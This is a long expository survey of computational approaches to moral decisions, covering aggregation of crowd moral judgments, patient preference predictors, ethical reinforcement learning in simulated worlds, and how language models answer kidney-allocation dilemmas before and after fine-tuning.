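All of these models assume that everyone has the same weights. Fitting separate weights to each person is difficult when most people answer only 13 questions. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes a compromise. It represents the characters by 18 shared features, so a choice about a female doctor helps estimate both the weight of being female and the weight of being a doctor. It then assumes that each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution around the group's average. The algorithm estimates the average, the spread and every individual's weights together.

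In a simplified example with one weight, suppose a group gives children an average weight of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between people. One person's answers suggest a weight of 1.0, with a standard error of 0.4. The group's average counts in proportion to 1/0.2² = 25, and the person's estimate in proportion to 1/0.4² = 6.25. The combined estimate is (25 × 0.4 + 6.25 × 1.0) / 31.25 = 0.52. As the person answers more questions, their own answers count for more. If the standard error fell to 0.1, the combined estimate would rise to 0.88.

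The algorithm also learns which weights tend to go together. Kim and colleagues expect people who value infants highly to also value pregnant women highly, so an answer about one can improve the estimate for the other. As an illustration, they estimated a group norm and individual weights using 1,287 answers by 99 respondents from Denmark.

The researchers tested the model on 130,000 answers from 10,000 people. They fitted it to eight answers from each person in groups of 4 to 128 people, then predicted each person's other five. Accuracy rose as the group grew, but not for a version that treated each person in isolation, because one person's answers then provide no information about another's. The model also predicted better than a version that used one set of weights for the whole group. In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer over dilemmas for which the model put the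 probability of swerving close to 50%, which suggests that a small difference in scores corresponds to a hard choice.

The method can misrepresent people with unusual views. Someone whose true weight for children is 1.0 but who answers few questions gets an estimate of 0.52. This makes sense for prediction, because most extreme estimates from a few answers are partly due to chance. But if the estimates are used as votes, the method moves a minority's votes towards the majority's view before anyone counts them.

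### Letting modelled voters decide

Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that turns such models into decisions. They took up a suggestion by Conitzer and others that models of many people's moral views could vote, and that individual mistakes might cancel out. They used 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask each person to choose between pairs of options.
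2. Fit a separate set of weights to each person's choices, here for 23 features. (The formula differs from Bradley–Terry only in using a bell curve for the random part of a choice.)
3. Average everyone's weights into one set.
4. When a dilemma arises, choose the option with the highest score under the averaged weights.

The models are averaged for speed, because a car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million of them. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that averaging makes the choice of voting rule unimportant. The averaged model represents a population of voters whose rankings vary at random around its scores. Any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will then rank the highest-scoring option first, or tied for first.

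This also prevents a known problem in voting, where removing a losing option changes the winner. Suppose half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. If first place earns four points, second place three and so on, x beats y by 6 points to 5 for every two voters, one from each half. If u and v drop out and the remaining options are scored the same way, y wins. Averaged weights avoid this because each option's score doesn't depend on which other options are available.

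On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged weights gave the same result as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore distorts the modelled vote very little, but this does not establish that the models match real people, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million respondents would have voted on the test dilemmas. In a simulation with 20 voters whose true weights were known, 30 answers per voter gave the right group decision 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92.4%. The real respondents gave far fewer answers each, but Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the resulting error to cancel out across so many people. Averaging would cancel random errors, but not a bias that most respondents share.

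They accept that the choice of features is disputable, since the system can use gender and profession in deciding who dies. They would like to add legal and ethical principles over time and use the vote only for cases those principles do not settle.

### When averages and majorities disagree

Suppose models of three people's choices score options A and B, and A's score minus B's is +3 for the first person and −1 for each of the other two. The average difference is +1/3, so A wins under averaging. B wins a majority vote, two to one. A third method adds up each person's probability of choosing A. Under the Bradley–Terry model these are 0.95, 0.27 and 0.27, a total of 1.49 expected votes out of 3, so B wins narrowly.

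The proof about voting rules does not resolve this, because it applies after the averaging, which has already let the first person outweigh the other two. People who defend averaging usually argue that it takes account of how strongly people feel, while those who defend a majority vote usually argue that one person should not be able to overrule two by feeling strongly.

Large learned weights can reflect consistent answers as well as strong feelings, which weakens the case for averaging them. Someone who always saves the younger group gets a larger weight for age than someone who cares just as much about age but answers less consistently. If some set of weights predicts every one of a person's answers correctly, doubling the weights fits the answers even better, so the data put no upper limit on the weights. This can easily happen with 14 answers and 23 features. Simple averaging may then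 give the most influence to people with the simplest rules.

A builder can prevent this by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size before averaging, or by giving each person's model one vote. It also helps to run several methods and pass a case to a person when the methods disagree. Freedman and colleagues instead pooled all the choices before fitting the scores, so each answer counted equally and there were no personal weights to average.

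### Fewer voters who know the subject

Noothigattu and colleagues also describe WeBuildAI, a system by Lee and others that applies the same approach to food donations. Lee's team developed it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that decides which of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries, receives each donation. The voters were a few dozen people with a stake in the result: donors, recipient organisations, the volunteers who deliver the food and the nonprofit's staff.

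Many of them compared up to 100 pairs, and their individual models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. This isn't directly comparable with the 76% for the Moral Machine, because disagreement between people doesn't affect a model of one person, and the choices were also different. But the result suggests that a builder can learn a good deal about someone who knows the subject and answers 100 questions.

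Who votes matters more when there are few voters. If most of them are volunteers, volunteers' concerns, perhaps including the length of the drive, will dominate. Recipient organisations also have a reason to slant their answers, as transplant centres do.

### Predicting what one patient would want

Sometimes only one person's view should count. When a patient can no longer make decisions, for example after a severe stroke, a relative or another surrogate usually decides, and the accepted standard is to choose what the patient would have chosen. Other people's preferences then matter only as evidence of the patient's own.

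Surrogates are not very good at predicting patients' choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates separately considered hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing treatment beforehand did not significantly help. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study in which discussion was associated with a clear gain in accuracy.

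Even high agreement can mean little when almost all patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and they agreed in 96% of cases. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. After correcting for chance with the formula used earlier for drift in people's answers, the surrogates' agreement was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect.

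Some surrogates are not trying to predict what the patient would choose, so a mismatch is not always a failed prediction. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. It would use large surveys to find how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, gender and religion, and then estimate what a particular patient would want. According to Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, its inventors thought it could inform a discussion, serve as a default that the surrogate can reject, or serve as a stronger default that only compelling reasons can override.

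*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 respondents would want a predictor involved if they were incapacitated. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors, but many thought surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to refuse expensive care.

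Critics objected that predicting a patient's wishes from demographic data does not respect the patient as an individual. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts and medical records. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what the patient would want.

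### What exists so far

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues describe the first predictor based on machine learning, which they built using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that its average accuracy reached 70.6%, about the same as surrogates or slightly better. As the stroke study shows, how good such a figure is depends on how often always giving the most common answer would be right.

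No tested version of the fine-tuned language model existed in April 2026, though Earp and colleagues were working on one. As evidence that it could work, they cite a study in which language models imitated 1,052 people after two-hour interviews. The models' agreement with people's survey answers was about 85% of the agreement between those people's own answers two weeks apart. Earp and colleagues say that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the 85% is relative to people's own consistency and the surrogates' figure is not. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the models would have matched 0.85 × 80% = 68% of them, the same figure as for surrogates. The survey questions also differed from those put to surrogates, so neither comparison shows much about medical decisions.

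In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) adds that the study's models were given the whole interview transcript when they answered. She expects a fine-tuned model to do worse, because it would have to rely on whatever it had retained from training on years of emails and posts.

### Objections to personalised prediction

Marchegiani's main argument is a dilemma. If the patient's emails and posts contain relevant statements, the family and doctors should read those statements. They can see when the patient wrote them, to whom, and whether it was a joke, while fine-tuning discards this context. If there are no such statements, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training data. It is then a demographic predictor again, but because it sounds like the patient, people may trust it more than they should. She proposes a search tool that quotes relevant statements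 with their date and source, sorted into those for and against a treatment.

Earp and colleagues had called a similar worry, that the model would fall back on majority opinion, a technical problem. They say builders can adjust how strongly fine-tuning favours the patient's own material, and experiments will show how well this works. They also note that a model can cite evidence for its prediction, such as an old email about a relative's stroke, which the family can then assess. This makes their proposal somewhat more like Marchegiani's. Her tool would be safer when the patient did write something relevant, because nobody would have to trust a model's summary of it.

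The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is a patient's own choices in hypothetical situations. Suppose a patient, while still well, chose between treatments in 30 such situations. None of them exactly matches the situation that later arises, so reading the answers doesn't settle what to do. A model with weights fitted to those 30 choices could still give a prediction based on the patient's own judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong is working on an approach that asks patients about concrete scenarios like these. With few answers, a builder might try to improve the estimates by using other people's choices too, as Kim and colleagues do, but that would bring back some of the demographic guesswork that personalised prediction was meant to remove.

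Funer and Hempeler raise a different objection, which would apply even to a very accurate predictor. Following Buchanan and Brock, they argue that writing an advance directive, a document in which people state their wishes for future treatment, is a decision as well as evidence of a preference, whereas a prediction is not a decision. They would give at least as much effort to helping people write directives as to predicting the wishes of those who haven't.

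Earp and colleagues agree that a directive should come first if a suitable one exists. But decades of campaigns have persuaded few people to write one, and Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes care match patients' goals more often. They also like other researchers' suggestion that a predictor could draft a directive for a healthy person to correct and approve. This would largely answer Funer and Hempeler's objection, because the person would have made the decision, provided they read the draft carefully.

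Critics also worry that relatives who disagree with a numerical prediction may feel they have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that using the predictor should be optional unless the patient is known to have wanted it, and that people should remain responsible for the decision. They add that a disagreement may help relatives notice when they are putting their own wishes before the patient's.

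A harder problem is deciding what the predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Schwan, that it should predict the treatment that fits the patient's values, even if the patient would have chosen something else. For example, a patient with a morbid fear of needles might have refused an injection that fit their values. Yet the tests that Earp and colleagues propose compare predictions with the choices competent people make in hypothetical situations, so correctly predicting the injection despite the patient's fear would count as an error.

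## Learning by reward in simulated worlds

The systems described so far answer one question at a time, but a robot makes a long series of small choices, and a step that looks harmless may lead to harm ten steps later. Reinforcement learning suits such problems because it scores whole sequences of actions.

At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a grid, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest total reward. Builders usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

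Many agents store an estimate of each action's value in each state, including the rewards that will follow. For example, an agent might try an action it values at 2, receive a reward of −1, and value its next action at 10. If it discounts future value by a factor of 0.9, the new estimate from this attempt is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. An agent that moves a tenth of the way towards each new estimate would then raise the action's value from 2 to 2.6. Over thousands of attempts, the values of earlier steps come to reflect the value of the goal they lead to.

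### A moral reward the agent has to discover

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) treats the correct moral reward as a fact about the world that the agent can't observe directly. The agent starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates them using evidence, such as people's answers to its questions.

In Armstrong's puzzle Cake or Death, an agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. Baking a cake earns 1 if baking is right, killing three people earns 3 if killing is right, and a wrong choice earns 0. On average, baking earns 0.5 and killing earns 1.5. The agent can also ask a companion which is right, which does not reduce the reward. Asking earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it is the best policy. With nobody to ask, the same agent would kill three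 people, because the puzzle has no penalty for killing wrongly.

Armstrong worried that an agent whose goals change as it learns might avoid information that would change them. In Abel and colleagues' approach, the agent's goal is always to do what is actually right and only its beliefs change, so it gains nothing by avoiding information.

In their other problem, the Burning Room, a robot fetches an object from a room that may be on fire. In a fire, the short route destroys the robot 70% of the time, while the long route is safe for the robot but loses the object 5% of the time. The reward for delivering the object is 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one. The penalty is 10 for losing the object and 0.5 for asking the owner. Losing the robot carries a penalty of 20 if its owner values it more than the object, and 5 otherwise.

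Abel and colleagues conclude that, if there is a fire, the robot should ask whether the owner cares more about the object. They value the long route at 5.7, and the short route at 6.5 if the owner cares more about the object and −11 if not. But if both cases are equally likely, asking and then taking the better route is worth (5.7 + 6.5) / 2 − 0.5 = 5.6, where 0.5 is the deduction for asking. This is slightly less than the value of taking the long route without asking.

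These values don't all follow from the stated rewards, either. The long route is worth only 5.2 once the penalty for a lost object is included. The figure of 6.5 is correct only if the object survives when the robot is destroyed, and −11 only if it doesn't. If the object survives, asking is the best choice, worth 5.35 against 5.2 for the long route. If it doesn't, the short route is worth −0.5 even to an owner who cares more about the object, so the robot should always take the long route and has no reason to ask.

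In both problems, Abel and colleagues set the rewards and calculated the value of each policy, rather than having an agent learn by trial and error. For larger problems, where exact calculation becomes intractable, they call for approximate methods with a guaranteed limit on the error.

### Penalties for departing from human behaviour

Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add penalties and bonuses to an ordinary task reward. The agent receives a penalty for an action that people almost never take if it is more likely than people are to take it. It receives a bonus for an action that people nearly always take if it is less likely than people are to take it.

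In the first world, a robot crosses a 10 × 10 grid to fetch milk. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and loses 1 for each step before that. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts a crying baby but hurts a quiet one. There are 48,620 shortest routes, and all earn the same task reward. With the added penalties and bonuses, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more, and still learned to reach the milk about as quickly.

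In two driving worlds, the car loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight. With the method, the car hit far fewer cats, with no significant change in collisions. When the task was to pick up elderly people stranded in traffic, the car rescued many more of them but earned slightly less task reward because it had to change lanes to reach them.

The "human" behaviour came from a program, which in the milk world wandered at random but, with 95% probability, avoided quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones. The robot comforted more babies than this program did because it learned to plan a whole route. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can recover rules that a programmer has put into the data, but it did not test whether an agent can find such rules in recordings of people. Wu and Lin also reported the best results from several settings, including the scale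 of the penalties, and a builder would have to search for good settings again for a new task.

The size of the penalty depends on the difference between the agent's probabilities and people's. Suppose the only choices are to step on a baby or go round, and people step on the baby 5% of the time. If the agent does so 90% of the time, the standard formula for the difference gives

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.95) ≈ 2.4.

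If the agent hurts babies 20% of the time, the result is only 0.14, although that is still four times as often as people do. The formula measures how unusual the agent's behaviour is, not how much harm it does, so it can penalise a harmless eccentricity as heavily as an injury and doesn't penalise a wrong that most people commit. Wu and Lin assume that most human behaviour is ethical and limit the method to norms that apply whatever a person is trying to do.

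### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an agent can earn 5 by taking a shortcut that breaks a norm once, or 3 by taking a detour that breaks none. Any penalty above 2 for breaking the norm makes the detour better. If the shortcut earns 9, the penalty must exceed 6. With the same norm and a penalty of 4 in both worlds, the agent keeps the norm in the first, where the shortcut is worth 5 − 4 = 1 and the detour 3, but breaks it in the second, where the shortcut is worth 9 − 4 = 5.

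The penalty needed to deter the agent also depends on how likely and how delayed it is. If the first shortcut breaks the norm only half the time, the penalty must exceed 4. If the penalty arrives ten steps after the reward and the discount factor is 0.9, a penalty of 4 counts as only about 1.4, and the agent takes the shortcut even in the first world.

An enormous penalty can instead make the car stay parked. If hitting a pedestrian carries a penalty of 1,000 and even a careful trip has a 1% risk of doing so in the simulation, each trip has an expected penalty of 10, which outweighs a reward of 3 per trip.

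Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, ran into this difficulty with versions of Wu and Lin's worlds. In the milk world, a bonus of 1 for each crying baby and a penalty of 1 for each sleeping one worked better than any other method they tried. In the driving world, rewards of 400 for each rescue and 20 for staying in lane produced many rescues, but also excessive lane changes and collisions.

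Dubey and colleagues then had a language model score each action from five moral viewpoints, and used the combined scores as rewards. The car rescued fewer people than it had with the hand-set rewards but balanced its goals better. In the milk world, the language model, GPT-4o-mini, sometimes chose to move through a sleeping baby after writing that this was wrong, even when another equally short route was open. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better. No people judged the agents' behaviour. Dubey and colleagues recommend the method only for routine, low-stakes tasks.

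Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, report how much agents gain from ethical violations in Craftax, a survival game. An agent trained only to score points killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Each extra violation was worth about 2.5 points in the dilemma about killing and about 1.1 in one about cutting down too many trees. A penalty of 2 points would therefore probably protect the trees but not the animals. Reducing violations to nearly zero lowered the agent's score by about 16%, regardless of the training method.

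### Ranking norms instead of pricing them

A builder can rank norms instead of deciding how much each one is worth. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this in 98 small worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. It sets weights so that a small improvement on a higher norm outweighs everything below it. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1, and the same formula would give a third norm at the top a weight of 20,200.

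In one world, the agent can do nothing and let five people die, divert the trolley so that it kills three, or push one person onto the track to save the five. If "do not harm anyone by pushing" ranks above "minimise deaths", the three choices score 0.995, 0.997 and 0.004 out of 1. An agent can therefore score almost perfectly while letting five people die instead of three. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent norms of equal force.

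Agents trained only to reach their goal often scored worse than agents that moved at random. In the standard trolley problem, with a ranking based on minimising harm, they scored 0.037, while random agents scored 0.297. A tuned penalty for breaking norms gave the best score in every reported world, with scores ranging from 0.786 to 0.996. A common method that adjusts the penalty automatically often did no better than training on the task alone.

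### Why the average can mislead

Across ten episodes, an agent that commits one violation in each has the same average as an agent that commits ten in one episode and none in the rest. Singh and colleagues argue that the difference matters in ethics because good behaviour in one episode does not undo harm in another. They trained an agent whose game score counts only while it stays within a per-episode limit on violations. With a limit of one and a game score of 34, the total is about 33 after one violation and about −2 after a second.

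They compared this agent with two others that had similar game scores in the dilemma about killing:

| Training method | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit within each episode | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Penalty adjusted to meet an average limit | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight on violations | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The builder still has to decide that one killing per episode is tolerable. The results come from a single game, with three training runs for each setting.

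### Letting moral theories vote

A builder who is unsure which moral theory is right can add up the theories' scores, weighting each by its credence, the probability the builder gives that theory. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) show in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* why this method is fragile. In their basic trolley problem, diverting the trolley harms one person instead of X people. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent actively causes.

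Suppose X is 4 and the credences are 60% for the utilitarian theory and 40% for the deontological one. Diverting the trolley spares three people, which adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and actively harms one, which subtracts 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the agent diverts it. If the builder sets the deontological penalty to −10 instead of −1, the amount subtracted becomes 4 and the agent does nothing. Both versions of the deontological theory rank the options identically, and the two theories share no unit for determining which penalty is right.

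Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tried Nash voting, in which a separate learning agent represents each theory and spends a fixed budget of votes to maximise that theory's score. The theory's credence determines how much its agent's votes count. In a single trolley problem, each agent spent its whole budget on the option its theory favoured, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were at risk. The method did somewhat better when the agents had to save votes for a second dilemma.

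Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another world the options had these scores:

| Option | Utilitarian | Deontological |
|---|---|---|
| Push a man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley, harming two | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, harming X | −X | 0 |

When X is 10, diverting is close to the best option under both theories, but Nash voting almost never chose it because it is not the best option under either.

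Variance voting, the alternative, rescales each theory's scores to the same typical spread before adding them. It found the compromise and responded to the number of people at risk, but adding an unwanted option could change the result. One such option was Ecoffet and Lehman's "doomsday" action, which scored −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one.

A simplified calculation with one decision, equal credences and X spread evenly between 1 and 10 shows the effect. Without the doomsday action, the agent diverts the trolley if more than about six people are on the track. With the doomsday action, the threshold rises to about 32. The added action widens the utilitarian scale far more than the deontological one, so the utilitarian difference between harming one person and harming ten becomes relatively smaller. It did not affect Nash voting. Kenneth Arrow's theorem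 implies that a voting method without random choice cannot both ignore unchosen options and always respect unanimous preferences, unless one theory decides everything.

Another failure arises only when the agent takes several actions in sequence. In one world, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. If the value estimates for each theory assume that the same theory will also decide the next step, the utilitarian vote for lying is too strong. The agent lies, but the deontological vote then prevents the push, so the lie achieves nothing. Estimating values from the actions the agent actually takes almost eliminated this mistake. Ecoffet and Lehman used only one training run for each variant, and training was sometimes unstable.

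Other researchers let people resolve more of the conflict. The 2025 paper *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* lets stakeholders rank the theories, with ties allowed. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin (2023) propose an adviser that learns a separate score for each moral value and has its user set minimum standards. If the user requires 80% of the best possible score on comfort and 75% on ecology, an action that reaches 85% and 80% is acceptable. When no action meets every minimum, the adviser reports a dilemma and presents the options. The paper's example is household electricity use, where running a washing machine when demand is high may require power from a coal plant.

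### What a small world can establish

A small simulation can prove that a method is unreliable. For example, a single trolley world shows that an unused option can reverse a variance vote, and a larger world would not remove that flaw. Simulations also let researchers compare methods under identical conditions and count thousands of violations without hurting anyone.

The success of Wu and Lin's milk robot is harder to generalise. The robot receives only its own position, so it learns a route through one particular room. If someone moved the babies, it would follow the same route until it had trained again. A real robot would also have to recognise a sleeping baby, whereas the simulation registers every contact automatically.

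A simulation's definition of a violation may also not match the moral one. Singh and colleagues count killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away as excessive force, even if the creature is attacking from that distance. In that dilemma, the agent without ethical training almost never broke the rule, so its low violation rate doesn't show whether it would follow the rule if it had an incentive to break it.

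Builders can test an agent further by changing the simulated world after training. They can move the babies, add a useless option, or raise the shortcut's reward from 5 to 9. If the agent keeps the norm only in the original world, its policy depends on that world's conditions, and its builder should expect it to break the norm in other worlds.

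## Putting a language model to a narrow dilemma

A language model can answer a moral dilemma before anyone has trained it on one. A developer who wants to use such a model therefore has to find out which verdicts it already gives before deciding whether to change them.

The builder writes the case as text, lists the answers the model may choose from, asks the same question many times, and compares how often the model gives each answer with how often people do. If the two differ, the builder can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of human choices.

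The same dilemma has to be put to a model many times because its answers are partly random. A model writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from the likely options. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0 the model almost always takes the most likely piece, and at 1 it follows the probabilities it has learned. A single answer can't show whether a model picks patient A 95% of the time or 60% of the time.

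The answer format also needs thought. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) accepted only the letter A or B, which made the answers easy to count. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) worried that a rigid format might cut short the model's reasoning and change its decision. They let each model write freely, as a doctor advising a patient, and had a second model extract the choice. A human reviewer checked 50 answers and agreed with the extracted choice in all of them.

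### Fourteen choices, sixty times each

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues tested a set of language models on 14 pairs of patients from McElfresh and colleagues' survey. Each patient was described by age, number of dependents and number of drinks per day. Nine pairs differed in one feature and five in more than one. Each model went through the list 60 times at temperature 1, with its earlier answers kept in its context, as a person would remember theirs.

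People went against the human majority in 17.3% of their answers. The models went against their own usual choices in between 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of theirs. Claude's published answers yield 6.2% only when compared with its own usual choices, so the figures show how divided each group's answers were, not how often the models agreed with people.

One objection is that this compares one model with many people. A single person also gives mostly the same answers when asked again, even on divisive kidney cases, so the models resemble one fairly consistent person. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use the same model for all its cases. If 60% of people favour one patient and the model always favours that patient, the view of the other 40% never affects a decision.

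When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose the same patient as the human majority. They did so less reliably when the patients had different numbers of dependents. Given two 32-year-olds who did not drink, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with one child over the one with two in 92% of runs, against the human majority. GPT-4o favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but always chose an 18-year-old without children over a 32-year-old with two.

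The results for dependents are also unstable. When the researchers changed the temperature from 1 to either 0 or 2, six models switched from choosing a patient with two children to choosing an otherwise identical patient with one. Randomness alone probably doesn't explain the switch, because most of these answers were unanimous at all three settings. The repeat runs may have differed in some other way, such as the order of the patients.

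The researchers also ran the 28 comparisons between Freedman and colleagues' eight patients, 30 times per model. Every model agreed with people about the top two patients and the bottom two. They differed over the middle four, shown here by the percentage of comparisons each patient won:

| Patient | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63 | 60 | 57 | 72 | 43 |
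| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56 | 58 | 72 | 47 | 68 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 44 | 42 | 29 | 53 | 34 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 36 | 41 | 43 | 31 | 51 |

DeepSeek-R1 ranked every 30-year-old above every 70-year-old, and Llama ranked every light drinker above every heavy one. People gave age more weight than drinking, but they still preferred a healthy, light-drinking 70-year-old to a heavy-drinking 30-year-old with a history of cancer. A model can therefore agree with people about each feature separately but choose differently when features conflict.

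Likewise, the models matched people on the pairs that Boerstler and colleagues had designed to be easy, but on several of those designed to be divisive, most models preferred the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to working hours and years of life gained, and less to waiting time and obesity.

### Models rarely tossed a coin

McElfresh and colleagues' respondents chose to toss a coin in 30% of their answers when they had the option. The models seldom did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so much less than people. Replacing the coin toss with "I need more information" or "Both patients are too similar" made little difference for most models.

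Raising the temperature to 2 made GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 choose the coin almost every time, but it also made much of their output gibberish. A builder can't use randomness to produce the indecision that comes from weighing the options.

Some later models decided just as readily. When Chandak and colleagues gave models medical dilemmas and removed the instruction to choose one of the two options, about 99% of the answers still recommended one.

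### Fine-tuning on human choices

A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original tables unchanged and learns a correction to each one. It computes each correction by multiplying two narrow tables together, so there are fewer values to learn. Correcting a table of 4,000 × 4,000 numbers directly would mean learning 16 million values. With a rank of 32, the setting Dickerson and colleagues used, the narrow tables measure 4,000 × 32 and 32 × 4,000, so the algorithm learns 256,000 values, or 1.6% as many.

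They fine-tuned four open models on choices by 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs. The first 30 choices from each person made up the training set of 3,960 examples, and the last 10 were for testing. They also trained two conventional models on the same data. The table gives the percentage of test choices predicted correctly:

| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin, before | With a coin, after |
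|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

Fine-tuning brought the models closer to people on particular features, so that the models chose the lighter drinker more often and the patient with fewer dependents less often. But a decision tree with at most four questions predicted choices between two patients slightly better than the best language model, and anyone can read it. When three numbers describe each patient, there is little reason to fine-tune a language model. A language model would have an advantage in cases written as free narratives, which this experiment didn't include.

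Fine-tuning also led the models to toss coins, but mostly in cases where the person had not. More than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because the models' input did not identify the person whose answer they were predicting. But if people toss a coin 30% of the time, 70% of randomly placed tosses would be wrong, so the fine-tuned models may have done only a little better than chance.

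In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to make the models imitate individuals by putting 20 of a person's choices in the prompt and asking for the other 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 58.5% to 64.2%, the best result of any language model, while GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 57.2%. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices reached 82.4%, so the examples contained enough information to predict most of the person's choices, but the language models made little use of it. Anyone who hopes to predict a patient's wishes by showing a language model the patient's past decisions should first test for this failure.

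### Responsible for the illness, but still in the draw

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) examined whether, in newer models, blaming a patient for an illness affects who gets the kidney. They tested 12 models in 19 configurations, because seven of the models can run with or without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before answering.

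In the first set of cases, patient B drinks heavily, takes drugs, smokes or eats badly, and patient A does not. On average, the models rated B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, and people rated it at 4.42. On responsibility for the organ failure, the models averaged 3.76 and people 3.94. The close match on behaviour depended partly on the format, since the models' average fell to about 4.0 when each question came in a separate conversation.

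In the second set, B has given up the habit, is unlikely to relapse and has the same prospects as A. The kidney can go to A, to B or to one of them at random. People chose A 67.6% of the time and B 3.2%, which leaves about 29% for the random draw. The models chose the random draw 82.6% of the time. They also agreed more strongly than people did that basing the decision on B's behaviour would be unfair (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9).

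The models' average ratings of B's responsibility were lower in this second set, but the lower ratings do not seem to explain the difference. When B knew about the risk, the models rated responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.07 out of 7, close to people's overall average of 5.17, yet they still gave the kidney to A only 24.2% of the time. The averages also include cases in which B could not easily have known about the risk, which lowered the models' ratings sharply and people's very little.

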